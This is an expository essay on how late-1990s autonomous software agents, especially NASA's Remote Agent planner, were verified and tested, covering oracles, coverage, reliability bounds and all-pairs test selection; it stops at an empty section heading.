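# How autonomous software agents were tested before deployment in the late 1990s

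## Autonomous agents and software testing in the late 1990s

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each one. In the 1990s researchers built agents that searched the internet for their users, agents that bought and sold goods, and NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft in May 1999. Developers had to find out before release whether an agent would behave acceptably. Most of their methods came from engineers who had tested simpler software, in which a programmer had specified every step. Their work raises the questions of how developers checked their agents, what they could not establish with those checks, and what would have been enough.

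### What counted as an agent

Researchers had no agreed definition of an agent. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) defined it as a computer system that acts flexibly in its environment, without direct human intervention, to meet its design objectives. By "flexibly" they meant that the system responds promptly to changes, takes the initiative towards its goals, and deals with other agents or people when that helps. They excluded thermostats and a small Unix program that displays an icon when mail arrives, because neither is flexible. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, used a broader definition. It includes a thermostat, because it runs continuously and its actions change what it senses next, but excludes a payroll program, which runs once and stops, and whose output normally doesn't affect its later input.

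The narrower definition of an agent is more useful for testing. A thermostat has one or two inputs and a single action, so a tester can try nearly everything it does. Programs that can reach the same goal in many ways are harder to test.

Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, presented the Internet Softbot as a kind of personal assistant. A user filled in a form saying what he or she wanted, and the Softbot worked out which internet services to use and in what order. For example, a directory service called netfind could supply a person's e-mail address, but only if given the person's city or institution. If the Softbot had neither, it could search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person, take the institution from the report, and pass it to netfind. If a service was down, the Softbot tried another way to get the information. It was still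 a prototype, and Etzioni and Weld (1995) acknowledged in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* that it rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot.

Trading agents could be much cruder. In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes described a web marketplace built at the MIT Media Lab, where a seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent then contacted buyers' agents and lowered its price as the deadline approached. It could close a deal alone unless the seller required approval. These agents followed one short rule for setting prices and another for choosing whom to contact next, without artificial intelligence or machine learning.

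The Remote Agent was the most ambitious of the three. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed it and tried it on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. In *NASA to test info tech in deep space*, a Nextgov news report from the month before the launch, Douglas Bernard of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory explained that the software was called an agent because it acts for the operations staff, doing tasks they would otherwise do themselves.

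Spacecraft operators had traditionally sent up a detailed list of timed commands, which a program on board issued at the set times. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, contrasted this with sending a goal, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week, and leaving the commands to the agent. Operators could also run the Remote Agent from a low-level script or give it a plan they had prepared on the ground. Engineers can check a command sequence line by line against the rules for safe operation before anyone sends it, but they cannot do this when operators send only a goal, because the commands do not exist until the agent is running.

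### Fixed models and learning

The Softbot and the Remote Agent both planned from a domain model, a description written by engineers of the available actions, the states of the system and the constraints among them. Such an agent adapts its actions to circumstances but does not change the model. The Softbot was therefore not learning when it worked around a broken service, because its descriptions of what each command does stayed the same.

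An adaptive agent changes its behaviour through learning. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, noted that this learning usually happens before release (off-line), typically through neural networks or genetic algorithms. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000, gave the example of evolving an agent's plan in a simulated environment. The plan is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters it to find one that meets the agent's goals well.

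Other agents keep learning while in use (on-line). WebWatcher, a prototype in Etzioni and Weld's survey, recommended which link on a web page to follow next and learned from the user's reaction. Gordon wanted planetary rovers, which may meet conditions that no designer foresaw, to keep learning too, but only if they could recheck after each change that they were still within set limits. Her work answered Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to find credible ways of preventing agents from doing harm before releasing them.

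Even when nobody wrote an agent's rules by hand, testers can test the version that goes into service, provided the agent stops learning at release. If it keeps learning, the version in service a month later may be untested. The two best-documented examples here, Kasbah's traders and the Remote Agent, did not learn at all, so success in testing either of them provides little evidence about how to test an agent that does.

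### How ordinary software testing works

Kasbah's price rule is simple enough to show the basic vocabulary. The *specification*, the statement of what the program should do, is that a selling agent on the "linear" setting lowers its price at a constant rate from the desired price at creation to the lowest price at the deadline. Chavez and Maes printed the log of one such agent, which had an ace of spades to sell. It started at 100, could go down to 50, and had 226 seconds in which to sell. After $t$ seconds its price should therefore be

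$$p(t) = 100 - \frac{50\,t}{226}$$

A *test case* is a set of inputs together with the output that the tester expects. With these settings and $t = 58$, the formula gives 87.2, and the log shows 87. The formula serves as the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. The other prices in the log agree with it too, after rounding:

| Seconds since creation | Price from the formula | Price in the log |
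| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95.6 | 96 |
| 21 | 95.4 | 95 |
| 39 | 91.4 | 91 |
| 58 | 87.2 | 87 |
| 77 | 83.0 | 83 |
| 96 | 78.8 | 79 |

Despite its six correct answers, this run had limited *coverage*, which is how much of a program, or of its possible inputs, a set of tests exercises. Users could choose a linear, quadratic or cubic price curve for a buying or selling agent, which makes six combinations. This run used the linear curve for both agents, so it tested only two of the six. It also does not show what happens when the deadline passes without a sale.

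If a programmer adds a fourth curve, a *regression test* repeats the old cases. If the price at 58 seconds is no longer 87, the new code has broken something that used to work. The Remote Agent team did this on a larger scale. Bernard and colleagues report that a new feature or bug fix went into a release only after the whole system had run a set of reference scenarios on every available testbed (a simulator or a set of spare hardware that stands in for the real environment).

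For larger programs, testers usually automate testing with what Pecheur calls a test harness, which is software that connects to the inputs and outputs of the part under test, feeds it one scenario after another, and signals an error when an output differs from the expected one. He adds that testing a complex system commonly takes more resources than developing it.

An agent could pass every such test and still have a poor specification. Engineers separate *verification*, checking that a program meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that the specification captures what people need. Kasbah illustrates the difference. Each of its agents accepted the first offer that met its current price. In the printed run, a buying agent correctly accepted the ace at 79, when its rule would by then have let it pay about 83. But when people tried the system in an experiment with playing cards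 and play money, they were disappointed to see agents take one offer while a better one was available. Most of these users knew how the rule worked and still thought the result "dumb". Verification would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the specification itself.

Testing methods were more developed in two neighbouring fields. In aviation, the 1992 standard DO-178B graded airborne software by the harm its failure could cause, and called for more evidence from testing, including measured code coverage, as the possible harm increased. Robert O'Keefe and Daniel O'Leary published a survey in 1993 of verification and validation for expert systems, which are programs that give advice by reasoning from specialists' knowledge. But people normally handled both the input and the output of an expert system. Jennings and colleagues point out that MYCIN, the standard example of an expert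 system, got its information through a user and returned advice to a human reader, who could presumably reject a bad answer. An agent, by contrast, acts on its environment directly. The Remote Agent's developers listed the lack of any prior experience in validating a system like theirs among the project's risks.

### The Remote Agent, from goal to command

The Remote Agent had four main parts. The *mission manager* stored the goals for the mission. The *planner* turned goals into a timed set of tasks. The *executive* carried out the tasks and reacted to what happened. *Livingstone*, the fault-diagnosis module, worked out the state of the spacecraft's devices and suggested repairs. The agent ran on top of the probe's regular flight software, which still handled the detailed control. A small interface program passed messages between the two and could start, stop or abort the agent.

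For the Deep Space 1 experiment, the mission manager contained only two goals. The first was to fire the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and the second was to spend an hour a day on orbit determination, working out the probe's position from pictures of known asteroids. Bernard and colleagues trace how the system handles the orbit determination goal.

The mission manager selects the goals for the next few days and sends them to the planner. The planner derives from its model that orbit determination requires pictures of asteroids, queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids, and schedules a task for taking the pictures. The model also requires the camera to point at the asteroid throughout, so if the probe is facing elsewhere, the planner inserts a turn beforehand. The model has similar constraints for other tasks, such as thrusting, which needs 2,416 watts and a steady heading,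 with the engine in standby immediately before and after. The planner searches for an arrangement of tasks that satisfies all these constraints. This search took 50 to 90 minutes per plan on the spacecraft's computer.

The executive receives the finished plan and breaks each task into commands, in this case a series of snapshots, while checking that the camera stays on. It works towards required states as well as issuing commands. In *Remote Agent Demonstration*, Dorais, Kurien and Rajan give the example of a device that must stay on for a set period. If the device goes off during that period, the executive issues whatever commands will turn it back on.

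Livingstone monitors the commands and the sensor readings. Its model describes each component as a small set of normal and faulty modes, and gives the readings that correspond to each mode. After a command to power up the camera, the switch and current sensors should show that the camera is on. If they do not, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits the readings. The executive then requests a repair, which may be as simple as sending the command again. Every component also has an "unknown failure" mode, so Livingstone can register a fault that no engineer described in advance.

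Most repairs of this kind leave the plan intact, because each task has some slack in its timing. If every repair fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that doesn't use the broken device.

The reasoning programs inside these parts were general-purpose, and only the models and some search settings were specific to the mission. Bernard and colleagues expected this to make later missions cheaper to validate, since engineers could reuse the planner's search program and check only the new model and settings. That assumes the reused code is sound, but according to Pecheur, the timing fault that interrupted the flight in May 1999 was inside the executive.

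Bernard and colleagues also argued that the Remote Agent posed no new kind of risk. Conventional fault protection and attitude control (the software that keeps a probe pointing the right way) already act on the current state of the spacecraft without waiting for an operator, and engineers gain confidence in them by testing. Pecheur, also at Ames, thought the step was much bigger, because an autonomous program contains a response to any combination of events that might occur, and tests can cover only a very small part of them. Bernard and colleagues may well be right that the software was not different in kind, but its resemblance to fault protection does not reduce the number of cases, which was Pecheur's concern.

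## Why conventional testing falls short for adaptive agents

The number of cases is the most obvious obstacle to testing an agent. There are several others, and some would remain even if a tester had time to run a billion cases.

### Too many situations

A tester can check a conventional spacecraft controller by attaching a test harness to its command channel and running the command sequences one by one. Pecheur points out that it is harder to make an autonomous controller carry out a chosen behaviour. The tester has to create a situation in which the controller will choose that behaviour, and there are far more situations than command sequences.

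The number of possible test cases grows exponentially with the size of the system. Thirty switches, each on or off, have $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion, and a tester who checked one per second would need 34 years. Each extra switch doubles that time. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that the Remote Agent's planner alone had billions of possible inputs and outputs. An adaptive agent's response may also depend on its past, so every possible history is another case to test. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) cites an agent system for steelmaking that performed very well in all its tests, but engineers would still have had to test every steel recipe with every configuration of the cooling boxes before releasing it for production.

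The large number of possible situations would be less of a problem if similar situations reliably produced similar behaviour. Engineers can extrapolate mathematically from a few observations of a linear control system to whole regions of its operation. *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001) reports that specialists who met in December 2000 wondered whether the uniform inference rules of a model-based agent would allow similar extrapolation, but considered the idea very speculative because such controllers are so complex and non-linear. A single comparison in a program can send two almost identical inputs down different paths, so passing a test on one may be no evidence that the program handles the other correctly.

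### The same test, a different run

An agent that runs several tasks concurrently can pass a test and later fail in the same scenario, because the steps of its tasks may interleave in a different order. The Remote Agent's executive ran tasks this way, and two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. Testers choose the inputs but normally can't control the order.

If a fault appears only under a timing that occurs once in a thousand runs, a hundred repetitions of the test have a 90% chance of missing it. The Remote Agent was interrupted in flight by a deadlock, in which two tasks each waited for the other. The deadlock required a timing that had never occurred in a year of testing. Different hardware can also change the odds, so a timing that is rare on the testbed may not be rare on the spacecraft.

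### No right answer to compare with

With Kasbah's price formula, a tester could calculate the correct price for any second of a sale. Many programs have no such oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers that nobody knew. Elaine Weyuker discussed programs without oracles in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Planners have the same problem, because engineers who already knew the best plan for every situation could store those plans and would not need a planner.

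Winikoff shows that correct behaviour is hard to specify even for a toy agent, a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. The obvious specification is that the robot eventually clears the grid. This is too strict if a blocked path puts some of the rubbish out of reach, so he weakens it to require that the robot clear the grid only if some sequence of actions would do so. That is still too strict. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, some action would succeed, but the robot has no way of knowing which, and a tester shouldn't fail it for choosing the wrong door.

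In another respect, the specification is too weak. It requires only that the robot clear the grid "eventually", so a robot that takes a century would pass. One fix that Winikoff offers is to limit the robot's effort to some multiple of the minimum needed. But the tester must then know that minimum, and finding it is a harder problem than the one the robot has to solve.

Testers can fall back on partial oracles, which check that an output breaks no rule but not that it is the best one. For example, they can reject a plan that points the camera at the Sun without knowing the best plan. These checks can fail in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss and the false alarm. A miss is a bad plan that passes, such as one that obeys every rule but wastes most of the fuel. If a rule is stricter than safety requires, the check will also reject some good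 plans, which are false alarms.

The difficulty is worse with adaptive systems. Pecheur and colleagues note that engineers mainly use them when they have no good model of the thing they want to control. A tester would need the same model to work out the right response.

### Full coverage of the wrong thing

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests execute, helps reveal gaps in the testing of ordinary software. It is much less informative for the Remote Agent's planner, because a handful of planning problems might execute every line of its general-purpose search program without using most of the constraints in its domain model.

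Testers of expert systems had already met this difficulty. *Designing a Testing Strategy for Expert Systems* (1988) explains that the usual strategies assume a program built from modules, but a knowledge base is in effect one huge program with no modules. Developers often tested such a system on cases with known solutions and corrected it until it got enough of them right. In *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, Barr (1997) objected that this could leave parts of the rule base untested, and proposed using coverage of the rules to guide the tests. Her solution works because testers can count rules, and they can also count the constraints in a planner's model.

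Learned weights are harder to test. A simple neural network multiplies its inputs by numerical weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. The code for this is a short loop, so a single test can achieve 100% code coverage and still tell the tester almost nothing about the network. Measuring coverage by the weights used is no better, since nearly all of them contribute to every output. Pecheur and colleagues add that most commercial testing tools were designed around the process of writing software, while a learning system's behaviour depends more on its training. When such a system fails a test, engineers often can't tell which part caused the failure.

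### What failure-free hours can show

A tester can also ignore the inside of the agent, run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean hours, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

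If the true rate were higher than $3/n$ failures per hour, at least 95% of $n$-hour tests would have produced a failure. After 300 hours without a failure, the upper bound is 0.01 failures per hour, which allows a chance of failure of up to $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or 18%, in a 20-hour run. The agent may be much more reliable than that, or even perfect, but the test cannot show it.

| Hours without failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Highest chance of failure in 20 hours |
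| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 2% |
| 3 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 0.000002% |

The last row matters because some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood began asking how Airbus had come to claim that its computerised flight controls met a requirement of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody had a way to demonstrate such reliability in complex software before it went into service.

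In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered ways to shorten testing for a system that is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour mission in a billion. The first is to test many copies at once, but even with 10,000 copies, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

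Another approach is to extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

The remaining shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run all three, and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. In principle, engineers could measure how often two good versions fail together, but Butler and Finelli show that this takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

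They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, even their target takes only about 1.3 years of testing. A planner may also receive inputs rarely, with only one request every few days. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) therefore defined reliability per request, as the probability that the system plans and carries out a response before its deadline. By this measure, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one request in 1,000. The Remote Agent's planner took 50 to 90 minutes per plan on the spacecraft's computer, so 3,000 runs there would take about three and a half to just over six months of continuous running.

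Faster computers make extensive testing easier. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The main doubt is then about the test harness and the oracle, which judges whether the software behaved correctly. A billion simulated hours without a reported failure are weak evidence of dependability if the oracle can't recognise the failures that matter.

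### When use differs from the tests

The bound also assumes that the agent will meet the same mix of conditions in use as it met in the tests. A small departure can ruin the estimate. Suppose that the agent from the example, with its 300 clean hours, spends a twentieth of its working time in a kind of situation that never came up in testing, and fails there about once an hour. Its overall failure rate could then be

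$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

per hour, and its chance of failure in 20 hours about 70% instead of 18%.

Any program may receive inputs that its testers didn't expect, but an agent also helps to create its inputs. When the Remote Agent turned the probe, it changed the camera's view. One unusual early choice can lead an agent into a sequence of situations that no tester has tried. A programmer who alters the agent's choices also alters the mix of situations it will meet, so it is difficult to specify a realistic mix in advance. Winikoff quotes developers who had to validate an agent system through extensive tests and found that such systems "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations".

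His rubbish robot has a simple fault of this sort. It keeps a map of how much rubbish is at each location, and he gives an informal proof that it will clean the whole grid. The proof depends on the unstated assumption that the map is accurate. When he started the robot with a map that showed rubbish where there was none, it went to the spot and kept trying to pick it up forever. A tester who always began with a correct map and let nothing else touch the grid would never have seen this. In use, a second robot or a passer-by could cause it by removing rubbish that was still on the map.

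### Learning changes what was tested

All these problems arise even with a program that stays the same. If the agent had run for 300 hours without failure but had updated itself after every hour, the testers would have tried 300 versions for an hour each. For the latest version alone, with $n = 1$, the bound is three failures per hour, which is useless. The other 299 hours count as evidence only if the testers have some reason to believe that the updates did not make the agent worse.

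Programmers can rerun their regression tests after each change, but an agent that learns in use may change many times with nobody there to rerun them.

Learning can also make an agent worse. Pecheur and colleagues mention the well-known tendency of neural networks to forget old responses, especially when the new training data do not represent the full range of inputs. An agent that learns after deployment gets its data from the conditions it encounters, so a rover that spends a month on sand could become worse at crossing rock and fail a test it passed before launch.

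Butler and Finelli noted that their calculation gets harder if the failure rate varies over time. Testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each stage of the mission, each time putting the system into a random state appropriate to that stage. Butler and Finelli were not writing about learning, but a learning agent's state at each stage includes what it has learned by then, from experiences it hasn't yet had at the time of testing.

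For systems that stop learning before release, the workshop participants thought black-box tests and statistics were the best methods available, but found them unsatisfying. They had no good way to tell whether the test data had gaps. If the test data come from the same collection as the training data, both may lack the same situations, and a trained system often can't detect when it is outside its range of competence.

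The participants could not say clearly what to require of a system that learns while in use. A controller that adapts to a hardware failure needs time to do so, and may be unstable or unsafe until it has finished. They considered requiring the controller to become safe again within a set number of seconds, but did not settle whether any unsafe interval was acceptable, which a tester must know to pass or fail such a system.

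### How much more can testers justify?

The $3/n$ bound uses only the number of clean hours, and testers usually know more than that. If a tester has read Kasbah's code and seen that the price follows a straight line, two correct prices determine all the others. A tester who treated the same program as a black box would need thousands of random checks to reach a much weaker conclusion.

Testers can use such knowledge to choose their cases. An hour of testing unusual combinations of settings may reveal more faults than weeks of routine operation. For trained networks, the workshop participants suggested dividing the inputs into regions where the network chooses similar actions, testing each region, retraining the network if it failed, and repeating the analysis. The weakness of all such methods is the assumption behind the selection, for instance that a fault will affect a whole region and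 not just a corner of it. I think structured selection is clearly the better way to find faults, but its pass rate is not an estimate of reliability, because the selected cases do not reflect how often each situation occurs in use.

Knowledge of a program's design can justify a different kind of confidence from testing. Butler and Finelli claimed that experiments cannot measure the reliability of critical software at the required level, but not that such software is bound to be unreliable. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that mathematical proof is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind, and that reliability analysis needs a design with few interacting components. A successful proof is evidence that the program has no relevant faults. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this from evidence that a program fails at some low rate.

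The two kinds of evidence can work together if engineers pair a complex program with a simple backup. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture makes an assessor's confidence easy to calculate. Suppose an agent fails on one demand in 1,000, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the backup at one in 100. A faultless backup never fails, so if these two chances are independent, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The backup must still detect when the agent is going wrong, so it needs at least a partial oracle on board.

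Developers can also restrict the conditions in which the agent works so that they more closely match the test conditions. The workshop participants proposed wrapping a neural network in ordinary code that keeps it within its range, and limiting how quickly its weights can change. This approach suits a short experiment with two goals, like the one on Deep Space 1, better than a planetary rover that has to learn to handle unforeseen situations.

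Finally, not every agent needs to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest", but a modest level may be enough for an experimental probe or a shopping agent. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. The level engineers can claim depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

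Strigini acknowledges that scheduled air transport is remarkably safe. This is consistent with the argument, because much of the evidence for that safety comes from years of service. A new agent has no service record, and if an agent keeps learning, each change makes its past record weaker evidence of how it will behave.

### Which limits are peculiar to agents

Most of these limits apply to complex software in general. Butler and Finelli had systems such as flight controls in mind, and Pecheur describes the timing problem as well known to designers of concurrent systems. The trouble with code coverage was familiar from expert systems. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, stress that knowledge-based systems, like other software, become reliable through disciplined programming and testing, though they also see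 essential differences between the two.

Winikoff considers the specification problem specific to agents, because they often work where nobody can guarantee success. This is only partly convincing, since a program that sends e-mail over an unreliable network can't guarantee success either. But an agent has many ways of trying, and a tester must judge whether it chose sensibly among them. Chen and colleagues describe a related peculiarity of planners, which can make a system fail even after programmers have removed every bug, for example because a sound search takes too long. But that could equally happen in a factory scheduling program that nobody would call an agent.

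Agents that learn while in use are the strongest case for treating agent testing as a separate problem. Such an agent changes its own behaviour and, through its actions, the situations it will meet, so earlier tests can become out of date in both respects. A mail filter may also learn after release, but it has little influence over which messages arrive next. The workshop participants agreed that agents that learn in use were much harder to verify than systems that stop learning before release, and suspected that the problem might be unsolvable as stated. The workshop report concludes that it was unclear whether even normal systems could be verified with any degree of success.

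## Selecting test cases and judging plans: the Remote Agent planner

The testers of the Remote Agent's planner had far too many possible inputs to try and no list of correct plans. They had to find the planner's faults on the ground, because nobody would read a plan in flight before the executive carried it out. The planner did not learn, so they did not have to deal with a program that changed itself.

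Smith and colleagues point out that a planner can fail by producing a wrong plan, such as one that breaks a safety rule, or by producing no plan within the time limit. They call producing a plan in time *convergence*. They could not require it for every input, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with problem size, so some searches will run out of time even though a plan exists. They wanted the planner to converge on all the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest. A missing plan is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, since the executive can keep the spacecraft idle indefinitely without harming it, but the mission gets little done in the meantime.

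### Testing every pair of values

The testers treated the planner as a black box with parameters that could each take several values. They chose most of their cases by *all-pairs testing*, in which every pair of values of any two parameters occurs in at least one case. In *The AETG System*, Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) describe a program they developed at the telephone research company Bellcore to generate such cases.

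Three on/off switches are enough to show how the method works. They have eight combinations, but four cases cover every pair:

| Case | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two of the switch columns contain all four combinations of on and off. If a fault depends on the position of one or two switches, at least one of these cases will trigger it. But no case has all three switches on, so the tests will miss a fault that needs all three on.

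With three switches the tester saves only four cases, but the saving is much larger with more parameters. Cohen and colleagues give an example with 13 parameters of three values each, where 15 cases cover every pair of values, out of about 1.6 million possible combinations.

The Remote Agent's testers used 20 parameters for the planner. These included the start time of the plan, the state of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph, the thrust level of the ion engine, the time the spacecraft needed for a turn, and the seed for the planner's random choices during its search. Several parameters had a huge or infinite range, so a test engineer who knew the domain model picked a few values that seemed likely to lie at important boundaries. For example, two of the values for the power estimate were 2,400 and 2,500, on either side of the 2,416 watts needed for thrusting. When the engineer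 had no strong intuition, the choice was a high, a middle and a low value.

The chosen values alone can be combined in about $3 \times 10^{10}$ ways, although some of these combinations could never occur in operation. The testers covered the pairs of values with 126 cases.

They divided these cases into three groups to avoid impossible combinations. One group of 24 cases was for a 12-hour scenario that did not use the engine. Another 61 were for replanning after a failure, when the spacecraft would always start from one of four idle states. The remaining 41 were for plans that started on schedule in a six-day scenario, where any starting state was possible. Grouping can increase the number of cases needed. In a telephone example from Cohen and colleagues, using two groups to avoid one forbidden combination takes 18 cases, while a single set that leaves out the combination takes 10. However,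 the larger set tests many of the pairs in both groups.

### How the number of cases grows

Smith and colleagues, citing Cohen and colleagues, write that the number of all-pairs cases is proportional to $(v/2)\log_2 k$ for $k$ parameters with $v$ values each. The formula is misleading for a test suite of ordinary size. For three switches it gives 1.6 cases, but we have just seen that four are necessary. In general, two parameters with $v$ values each have $v^2$ pairs of values, and a test case can contain only one of them, so an all-pairs set needs at least $v^2$ cases.

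Cohen and colleagues quote the formula as a result by the mathematicians Gargano, Körner and Vaccaro for very large $k$. The result does not include a method for constructing the cases, and Cohen and colleagues thought the number of cases was unlikely to grow only linearly with $v$ when $k$ is moderate.

They also give a bound of their own. A test case picked at random contains any given pair with probability $1/v^2$, so on average it covers $1/v^2$ of the pairs that are still missing. At least one possible case must do as well as the average. If the tester always adds the best available case, then after $r$ cases the number of missing pairs is at most

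$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{v^2}\right)^r, \qquad\text{where } N = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,v^2$$

is the number of pairs at the start. This falls below one, which means that no pairs are missing, once $r$ exceeds $v^2 \ln N$. The bound is generous: it gives 59 cases for the 13 three-valued parameters, where 15 are enough. But it shows that extra parameters are cheap, because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, while extra values are expensive.

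Cohen and colleagues saw this when they generated tests for two releases of a network monitoring system. The first release had 61 parameters and needed 41 test cases. The second had 75 parameters but needed only 28, because it had 14 fewer parameters with four values.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a version of the formula for covering every combination of $m$ parameters, $(v/2)\log_m k$. This can't be right, because it gets smaller as $m$ grows. A set of cases that covers every triple also covers every pair, so it can't be smaller than the smallest all-pairs set. These mistakes do not affect the 126 cases, because the testers generated them with a program instead of estimating their number from a formula.

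### Changing one value at a time

An all-pairs test case usually differs from the normal scenario in many values. When a case failed, the testers often couldn't tell which value was responsible, especially if the planner had produced no plan to examine.

The testers therefore added a second set of cases, called *all-values*. Each case changed one parameter from a baseline known to give a valid plan, and the set included every chosen value at least once. If a case failed, the changed value must have triggered the failure. When a failed all-pairs case shared a value with a failed all-values case, the testers provisionally assumed that both had the same cause. They investigated the all-pairs case further only if it still failed after a programmer had fixed the bug.

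Changing one value at a time requires one baseline case plus one for each remaining value, which makes 54 cases for the 20 parameters. The testers again made a separate set for each of the three groups, for a total of 119 cases.

The 119 one-change cases add little coverage, since an all-pairs set already includes every value. Cohen and colleagues compare the two methods on a telephone switch with four parameters of three values each. Both methods need nine cases, but the all-pairs set covers all 54 pairs of values and the one-change set covers only 30. The one-change cases were worth running on the planner mainly because they made failures easier to diagnose.

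Smith and colleagues say the whole suite had 289 cases, but the 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces they list add up to 267. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface tests twice. Bernard and colleagues mention a batch of 269 planner tests, which also suggests that the true number was about 270.

### Checking a plan against the rules

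Checking for convergence automatically is trivial, since it only requires testing whether a plan arrived before the time limit. Checking that a plan is correct takes more work. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe the program they wrote for this at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It loads a finished plan into a database and turns each rule into a query. Checking a plan is much easier than planning, because the program examines one given plan instead of searching for one. A typical check took about two minutes.

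One of the planner's constraints concerned the schedule of the ion engine, which consisted of periods of thrusting and periods of idling. The constraint was that these periods must follow each other without gaps. An idle period therefore had to begin at the exact moment when a thrust period ended, and end at the exact moment when another began. The checker splits this into two rules, so that a failure points more precisely to the fault. In first-order logic, which can express statements about "every" and "some", the rule for the end of an idle period is

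$$\forall x\,\big[\mathrm{Idle}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,\big(\mathrm{Thrust}(y) \wedge \mathrm{Meets}(x,y)\big)\big]$$

In words, for every idle period $x$ in the plan there is some thrust period $y$ such that $x$ ends exactly when $y$ starts.

Suppose a plan has the engine thrusting from hour 0 to hour 5, idling until hour 7, and thrusting again until hour 12. The checker finds the one idle period and a thrust period that starts at hour 7, so the plan passes. If the second thrust period started ten minutes later, the plan would fail, and the checker would identify the idle period that broke the rule.

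In two cases, a plan can pass without fully testing the rule. If the plan contains no idle period, the formula is automatically true but the rule is untested, so the checker lists such passes separately. If an idle period lasts until the end of the plan, whether thrusting follows depends on the next plan, so the checker accepts the current one and lists the part of the rule that remains to be checked.

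The planner had more than 200 constraints of this kind. Feather translated a few by hand in a pilot study and then wrote a program that translated all of them. When engineers changed the constraints, the testers could run the translator again and get an up-to-date checker.

If a plan breaks a constraint in the domain model, the planner's search program has a bug. But the search program may follow the model while the model is wrong, and Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself. They wrote a second, much smaller set of requirements in first-order logic and had spacecraft engineers review an English translation. The checker then tested each plan against both the model's constraints and these requirements. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might be incomplete and that the English might not match the logic.

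The second set of rules also served as a check on the planner's constraints. The planner's language was quite limited, so engineers sometimes had to break one simple rule into several constraints. The database language was less limited, so Smith could write the original rule as a single query and check whether the separate constraints had the intended effect.

The checker could have bugs as well. False alarms were fairly easy to recognise. Feather was not an expert on the planner, so if the checker reported many errors, he assumed that he had misunderstood something. This was a good assumption because real errors in the plans were rare. Missed errors were harder to find, because nothing looks wrong when a bad plan passes. To find them, the developers used the planner's record of which constraints had led to each activity. If the record included a constraint that the checker had not applied,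 the checker was incomplete. Feather also put deliberate errors into good plans to see whether the checker caught them.

### What the tests found

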